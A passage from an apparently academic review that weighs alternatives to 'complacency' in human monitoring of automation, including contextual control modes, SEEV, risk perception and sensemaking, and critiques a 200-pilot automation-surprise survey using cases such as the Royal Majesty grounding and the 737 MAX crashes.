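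Tests after the accident support part of the claim about the alarm. When engineers broke the connection in the antenna cable, the receiver switched to dead reckoning within three seconds and closed the switch meant for the external alarm. An alarm connected to that switch would have sounded less than an hour after the ship left Bermuda. The tests could not show what the officers would have done next, but the officers had responded to the position alarm on earlier voyages.

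## How the proposed replacements measure up

Dekker and Hollnagel advise researchers to study the characteristics of performance instead of inferred states of mind, which is useful only if someone names the characteristics. Hollnagel had already named some in a paper for NATO's *Collaborative Crew Performance in Complex Operational Systems* (1998), which *Human factors and folk models* cites. Other researchers have modelled how operators divide their attention, where they look, how they judge risk and how they make sense of surprises.

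### Orderly performance

Hollnagel recommended measuring how orderly people's work is. A researcher could record how long a controller pursues one goal before switching to another, whether she divides her time among goals by a recognisable strategy, and whether she responds to new information promptly, late or not at all. He wanted researchers to measure people and machines together, because he thought nobody could measure thinking apart from its situation. A researcher could do all this without waiting for a failure.

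He interpreted such measurements with his contextual control model. In this model, working conditions such as time pressure and familiarity affect how much control people have over a situation, and their behaviour falls into characteristic modes.

| Control mode | How a person chooses the next action | Timing of responses |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic | By looking ahead to higher goals and how the steps depend on one another | Precise |
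| Tactical, attended | By following a plan or known procedure | Timely |
| Tactical, unattended | By following a routine in a detached way, guided by expectation | Possibly delayed |
| Opportunistic | By reacting to whatever stands out or is habitual | Lagging |
| Scrambled | Almost at random, in the extreme case in a panic | Unpredictable |

Unattended tactical control is the closest of these to complacency. An operator in this mode does familiar work in an orderly way but may respond late or inconsistently when something changes. Hollnagel's model therefore still contains inferred states, and he conceded that the level of control is "a hypothetical state which cannot be measured directly". He also wrote that scrambled control involves a complete loss of situation awareness, although a few pages earlier he had used situation awareness as an example of a folk model.

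An investigator could also use this model circularly, by inferring unattended control from a late response to an alarm and then using it to explain the delay. To avoid this, the investigator would need to classify the operator's behaviour from earlier in the shift and show that operators in unattended control answer alarms later than others.

Orderliness can also be a poor guide to whether anyone will catch a failure. The Royal Majesty's officers plotted the ship's position every hour, which would have looked orderly to an observer, but the positions were wrong. Hollnagel's advice to study people and machines together works better here because it would lead a researcher to compare the charted position with the ship's true position and ask why the autopilot accepted bad data.

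In *Testing Hollnagel's Contextual Control Model*, Stanton, Ashleigh and colleagues tested the model with 24 teams of four people. Each team ran a simulated gas network for about an hour, keeping pressures within limits as demand changed. Some teams worked in one room and others in separate rooms, linked by telephone and video. Half the teams had a pictorial display of pipes and valves, and half an abstract display in which a changing polygon showed the state of the network. One researcher watched the recordings and assigned each minute to one of four modes, treating tactical control as a single mode. A second researcher coded three of the 24, and the two researchers' codes agreed fairly well (a correlation of 0.79).

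The researchers predicted that teams would move through the modes in order, for example from tactical to opportunistic to scrambled. Only five of the teams' 280 mode changes skipped a mode. This is weaker support than it looks, because almost any gradual change would produce the same pattern. A temperature recorded every minute as cold, cool, warm or hot would also nearly always move between neighbouring categories.

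In the study by Stanton and colleagues, teams in one room spent more time in tactical control, while teams in separate rooms with the pictorial display spent more time in scrambled control. The modes therefore seem to vary with working conditions, which an employer can change. Palmqvist, Bergström and Henriqson have since built a protocol that uses observation and questionnaires to describe teams' behaviour in terms of the same modes, instead of sorting it into good and bad. But Stanton and colleagues did not test whether people in one mode miss more automation failures than people in another, which anyone replacing "complacency" would need to know.

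### An attention model with feedback

In their 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey propose a more direct replacement, a model that connects complacency and automation bias through attention. It starts with "complacency potential", an operator's tendency to monitor a system too little. The operator's attitudes, her other tasks and the system's reliability all affect whether she shifts attention away from the automated task. If she does, she may know less about what the system is doing and may miss a failure or follow wrong advice.

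The outcome then affects the operator's complacency potential. If nothing goes wrong, she has no reason to change, and this potential grows through what psychologists call learned carelessness. Discovering even one failure may considerably reduce her trust.

The feedback makes this model a better explanation than self-satisfaction, because it specifies an order of events and a way to interrupt them. But the model includes no rate of change, so nobody can use it to predict whether an operator will start checking less after ten trouble-free hours or a thousand, or how long one failure will keep her alert. The invented rule for the pharmacist in the previous section was much cruder, but it gave such numbers.

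Numbers could help explain why an operator stops checking an automated monitor. Suppose the monitor misses 4% of faults, and she thinks it worth checking as long as she believes it misses more than 3%. She will keep checking if she learns about every miss, but if she learns about only half of them, she will come to believe the rate is 2% and stop. She will then notice even fewer misses, so the monitor will seem even more reliable.

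In this version, an operator stops monitoring because she has too little information, and she need not be pleased with herself or the machine. A researcher could test this by giving half of the participants, after each session, a list of the failures they missed. If they monitored no better in later sessions than the other half, lack of information was probably not the main reason for poor monitoring.

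Evidence on the loop is mixed. Monitoring declined with experience in Bailey and Scerbo's studies, as the model would predict, but it did not keep declining in Bagheri and Jamieson's experiment. A defender of the model could attribute the difference to the tasks or the participants, but this would only be an excuse unless the model specified beforehand which tasks strengthen the loop and which weaken it.

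### Predicting where people look

Christopher Wickens, an American psychologist who studies attention in aviation, developed a model that does produce numbers. It is called SEEV, after its four parts: salience, effort, expectancy and value. In its simplest form, the attraction of a display or other area *A* is

*P*(*A*) = *s*S − *ef*EF + *ex*EX + *v*V

S is how strongly the area stands out, and EF is the effort of moving the eyes or head to it. EX is how often the operator can expect new information there, and V is how much that information matters to her work. The lower-case letters are the weights on each part.

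In an invented example, every weight is 1. A tracking display scores 1 for salience, 0 for effort, 4 for expectancy and 3 for value, so its total is 1 − 0 + 4 + 3 = 8. The engine gauges are off to one side and seldom change, so their total is 1 − 2 + 1 + 3 = 3. If the operator divides her looks in proportion to these totals, the gauges will get 3 of every 11 looks, or 27%. Moving them next to the tracking display would reduce their effort score to 0, which would raise their total to 5 and their share of looks to 38%.

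In 2003 Wickens and colleagues used a version of the model based on expectancy and value to predict how pilots in a flight simulator would divide their looks between the instruments and other areas. It accounted for 94% of the variation in where they looked in one experiment and 90% in another. Trust ratings shared only 12% of their variation with the gaps between looks in Toronto, but they were used to predict differences between people, which is harder. The model mostly predicted average differences between areas, and any model that ranked a pilot's main flight instruments first would account for some of those differences.

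The prediction also depends on when researchers choose the numbers. Eye movements can show that the numbers are wrong if researchers set them beforehand from a description of the task. But researchers who adjust four values and four weights after seeing the eye movements can fit nearly any pattern, which makes the model as hard to refute as critics say complacency is.

SEEV can supply a standard for adequate monitoring, which the 2010 definition of complacency lacks. Expectancy and value describe where an operator should look, while salience and effort describe how a display's design can draw her attention elsewhere. A researcher can therefore use expectancy and value to calculate the standard, then compare it with where she actually looks. An operator who meets this standard and still misses a failure has not monitored too little. The standard's quality depends on the values used to calculate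 it, though, and people may disagree about how much an engine warning matters compared with keeping an aircraft level.

The basic formula covers looking but not noticing, so, like the pharmacist's rule, it can't explain why Duley and colleagues' participants missed failures where they were already looking. Wickens and others later added a step for noticing, which depends on how conspicuous a change is and how far it is from where the person is looking. Expectancy also needs more detail, because if it depends only on the average failure rate, it can't account for the advantage of varying reliability in the 1993 experiment.

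### Risk perception and risk tolerance

In a 2012 paper that Aerossurance quotes at length, Innes-Jones recommends describing how people perceive and tolerate risk instead of "applying an ill-defined label such as complacency". Someone who takes no precautions may not have perceived the danger, or may have judged it too small to matter. For instance, a worker wearing fall protection may play down the risk of working at height because the equipment makes him feel safe.

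She argues that these concepts are easily understood and better grounded in theory. The first point is weak support in this dispute, because Hollnagel defined folk models as notions that experts and non-experts commonly share. Her distinction is still an improvement, because it separates two problems with different remedies. A worker who thinks trains are rare on a line needs to see the timetable, but one who knows how often they run and crosses anyway may need an easier way to stop them, or a manager who accepts the delay.

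Researchers can use the distinction to explain behaviour only if they measure perception and tolerance separately from that behaviour. They could ask track workers before a shift how likely a train is to come during a five-minute walk on the line, then ask what chance they would accept to avoid arranging protection. The answers should predict who later walks without it. An investigator who concludes that a worker tolerated the risk because he walked on the line has described the behaviour without explaining it.

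Neither alternative covers every case. The railway lookout at Hest Bank may have meant to send a warning and then forgotten, which is a failure of memory rather than judgement. Someone who reads a gauge without taking in what the reading means has not perceived the risk, but saying so does not explain why.

Innes-Jones also summarises earlier research in terms close to the pharmacist's rule. An operator weighs the lower workload from monitoring less against the risk that the automation fails. Experience may make that risk seem smaller. If it were given numbers, this would be a testable rule about when people check, and more useful than the two new terms.

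### Surprise and sensemaking

In *Models of Automation Surprise* (2017), De Boer and Dekker favour a model by Rankin, Woltjer and Field that is partly based on Hollnagel's work on control. The model describes sensemaking, which is how people fit what they observe to what they expect. A pilot begins with a "frame", an understanding of what the aircraft is doing, which guides what he looks for. He may overlook or explain away signs that don't fit. When the mismatch becomes large enough, he is surprised, and he either adjusts the frame or starts to question it altogether.

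A frame has specific content, unlike self-satisfaction, so an investigator can ask what the pilot expected the autopilot to do next and why. The model is less specific about how large a mismatch with the frame has to be before the pilot notices. It can therefore describe both a pilot who noticed and one who did not, but it can't predict which pilots will notice.

All the proposals can be applied to one episode, in which the Royal Majesty's officers read coordinates from a GPS screen without noticing the small letters that marked the data as unreliable.

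| Approach | Possible account of the missed letters | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual control | The officers were following a routine with little attention to feedback | They responded promptly to other small changes on the same watches |
| Attention model with feedback | Long experience without a serious failure had drawn their attention elsewhere | Officers new to such equipment miss the letters just as often |
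| SEEV | The letters were small and seldom changed, so they attracted few looks | Eye tracking shows officers looking straight at the letters and still missing them |
| Risk perception and tolerance | They thought a GPS failure unlikely or not very dangerous | Officers who rate it as likely and dangerous miss the letters just as often |
| Sensemaking | The steady map fitted their belief that the ship was on course | Officers miss the letters just as often when the map jumps |

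Researchers could make all but the first of these observations in a ship simulator. The first would require records of how the officers behaved on those watches. More than one account could be right, since small letters and a steady map may each have made the error harder to notice.

### What 200 pilots reported

De Boer and Dekker tried to choose between the attention model and the sensemaking model using a survey of airline pilots. De Boer and Hurts had designed the survey, reported in *Automation surprise*, to find out how often automation surprises pilots in routine flying. Two hundred pilots, recruited through the Dutch pilots' association, websites and pre-flight briefings, returned the anonymous questionnaire. Of these, 96% were men, 54% were captains and 42% were first officers. Their median age was 38 and their median experience was 7,500 flying hours.

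In a questionnaire, De Boer and Hurts asked pilots to recall the last time they had exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?", and 180 described such an event. De Boer and Hurts estimated that a pilot has about three a year. In 90% of the reported events, the aircraft did not enter an undesired state, and only one event led to damage.

De Boer and Dekker derived three contrasts from the two models. If the attention model is right, they argued, a surprise should reduce trust considerably, an alarm or a colleague should usually reveal the problem, and pilots should blame too much trust or poor situation awareness. If the sensemaking model is right, trust need not fall, pilots should often discover the problem themselves, and lack of knowledge about the automation should be the main cause.

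| Question about the last surprise | Answers |
|---|---|
| Did your trust in the system change? | 59% reported no change, and 9% chose one of the three highest ratings for lost trust |
| Who or what discovered it? | The pilot in 89% of cases, an alerting system in 7%, a colleague in 5% |
| What caused it? (several answers allowed) | System malfunction 63%, wrong manual input 24%, lack of system knowledge 19%, too much trust or complacency 12%, lack of situation awareness 8% |

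De Boer and Dekker also asked how often each cause is involved in automation surprises generally, on a scale from 1 (never) to 6 (very often). Wrong manual input averaged 3.4, lack of knowledge 3.1, too much trust 2.9 and lack of situation awareness 2.6. They concluded that the data fitted the sensemaking model on all three points.

The percentages for causes are not comparable because they have different bases. Pilots gave 315 reasons for 180 events. The 12% for too much trust or complacency is 38 of the 315 reasons, whereas the 63% for system malfunction is a share of the 180 events. As a share of events, too much trust or complacency comes to 21%. De Boer and Dekker do not state the base of the 19% for lack of knowledge. If it is also a share of events, about 34 pilots chose lack of knowledge, slightly fewer than the 38 who chose too much trust or complacency, and this would reverse the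 ranking that supports the sensemaking model.

The most common answer was that the system had malfunctioned. De Boer and Dekker reason that certified aircraft equipment seldom breaks, so they interpret this answer as a sign that pilots misunderstood systems that were working as designed. They may be right about many cases, but they did not check individual events, and they acknowledge that a system can also work correctly in a way its designer never intended. Their interpretation turns the largest group of answers into support for the model they prefer. It also replaces the pilots' accounts of what happened with the researchers' opinion of what the pilots failed to understand, which Dekker has often criticised investigators for doing.

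The answers about discovery have a simpler explanation than sensemaking. Someone who exclaims "What is it doing now?" has already noticed something, so pilots asked about such moments are more likely to recall events they discovered themselves. Two pilots share an airliner's cockpit, and if each were equally likely to notice a problem first, pilots should have named their colleague about as often as themselves. Only 5% named their colleague, which suggests that pilots remember their own discoveries better, took credit for shared ones or were responding to the wording. De Boer and Dekker mention memory and self-esteem as possible explanations but consider them slightly far-fetched.

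More importantly, pilots can't report failures that nobody noticed, so the survey leaves out the missed failures that complacency researchers study. Pilots could report discovering 89% of the surprises they remember even if they overlooked most of the failures that occurred.

The results on trust are also less decisive than they look. De Boer and Dekker themselves say the attention model implies only that one failure "may" reduce trust considerably, which is consistent with the 59% who reported no change. The sensemaking model implies that trust does not necessarily fall, so almost any result would have been consistent with it. Many surprises also give a pilot no reason to trust the automation less. One pilot described an aircraft turning back towards the start of an approach after someone had programmed a new approach, and said it was clear why this happened.

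De Boer and Dekker support their conclusions with statistical tests that compare the pilots' answers with an even spread across the available options. The tests show that pilots did not choose at random, but they can't show which model explains the pattern, since we would expect an uneven spread under either model.

Self-reports like these are good evidence of how often pilots remember being surprised and what they believe went wrong. They can't show how often pilots checked a display or what they missed, and people who trusted a machine too much may not realise it. A simulator experiment could better distinguish between the models. Researchers could teach half the pilots how an obscure autopilot mode works, then give half of each group a long run of trouble-free flights before the mode behaves unexpectedly. If knowledge of the mode strongly affected detection and the trouble-free flights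 had no effect, the result would favour the sensemaking model. The opposite result would favour the attention model.

The survey also creates a difficulty for Dekker. In 2004 he and Hollnagel argued that no observation could count against complacency, but in 2017 he and de Boer presented observations as evidence against the 2010 model of it. He can reconcile these positions by accepting that the model is specific enough to be proved wrong. But then he can't dismiss it as the kind of folk model he criticised in 2004, which he and de Boer appear to do when they conclude that terms like complacency have no explanatory power and serve only to blame the operator.

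### The critics' own terms

Some of the labels that critics prefer to "complacency" are as hard to refute. Dekker and Siegenthaler describe a "new view" of human error, in which investigators ask why people's actions made sense to them at the time. The question is good because it directs investigators to what the person could see and was trying to do, but "it made sense to him" is a poor answer because it fits every deliberate action. For example, the second officer of the Royal Majesty told his captain that he had seen a buoy when he had not. This presumably made sense to him, but admitting that he couldn't find the buoy would have too, so the answer doesn't explain why he chose one over the other.

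Dekker and Siegenthaler add that the same action may make sense to other practitioners. Researchers could test this by putting 30 officers in a simulator with the same map, lookout reports and captain on the telephone. If many claimed to have seen the buoy, something about the situation encouraged it. If none did, the investigator would have to look for a reason specific to the original officer.

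Sensemaking has a similar weakness. If a pilot misses a warning, an investigator can say that the pilot's frame kept him from seeing it, and if he notices it, that he reframed. The concept can explain either outcome, which was Popper's complaint about Adler's psychology. Investigators can avoid this problem by specifying the frame. For example, the cockpit voice recorder or the pilot's testimony might disprove the claim that he believed the autopilot would hold 3,000 feet.

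"Drift into failure" is Dekker's term for how an organisation can move towards an accident through small changes that each seem reasonable. His *Why we need new accident models* argues that drift is hard to model in the usual vocabulary of accident research, with its "mechanistic metaphors" for the internal workings and failings of operators and organisations. He might therefore reject a demand for parts and activities as the wrong standard. But an account of drift should still imply something that an investigator could fail to find, or it has the same fault as the complacency label.

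Any organisation that has an accident will have changed in some way beforehand, and an investigator who knows the outcome can present those changes as steps towards it. Uber's decision to put one operator in each car instead of two looks like drift after the crash in Tempe, but might otherwise have looked like a sensible saving. To make a claim of drift testable, an investigator could choose a measure before looking at the records, such as the proportion of recordings that supervisors reviewed each month. If that proportion had stayed the same for years, supervision had not drifted, however poor it was. The investigator would also need to know how many similar organisations made the same changes without an accident.

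Hollnagel and Dekker now base their criticism of the field on the difference between work as imagined, in procedures and designs, and work as done. They argue that people constantly adjust what they do to fill the gap, and that this variability is an asset systems cannot do without. In one of their examples, the standard display on a new patient monitor did not suit heart operations, so anaesthetists had to relabel and rearrange its channels before each one. The anaesthetists came to call the rearranged display the "normal" screen.

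They also hold that work as imagined and work as done will always differ. This is probably true, but only because no description includes every detail of a job. So finding a gap after an accident does not by itself explain the accident, just as finding something the operator didn't know does not explain why she failed. The investigator has to identify a particular difference and show that it contributed to the accident.

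They also lack a clear standard. They recommend keeping the variability of work "within acceptable limits" but don't define the limits. An investigator who sets them after an accident could easily judge the operator's adjustment unacceptable because it failed, while counting the same adjustment on an ordinary day as valuable expertise.

These terms do differ from "complacency" in whom they blame. An operator is less likely to lose her job over a vague statement that her actions made sense than over one that she was complacent. Saying her actions made sense may also lead investigators to ask her useful questions, as Hollnagel and Dekker recommend, such as what gets in the way of her work. That is a good practical reason to prefer their vocabulary, but it is not evidence that their explanations are correct, and "drift" could just as easily become an accusation against managers.

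Hollnagel and Dekker are more convincing when they describe a specific case. In two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, software repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. Hollnagel and Dekker write that neither pilots nor airlines were ever told about the software, so pilots had no chance to prepare for it. Because they specify what the pilots did not know, their explanation can be checked, and part of it is wrong. Boeing told airlines about the software in November 2018, after the first crash and four months before the second. The second crew used the switches that were supposed to stop it and still could not recover, so telling pilots about it was not enough to prevent another crash.
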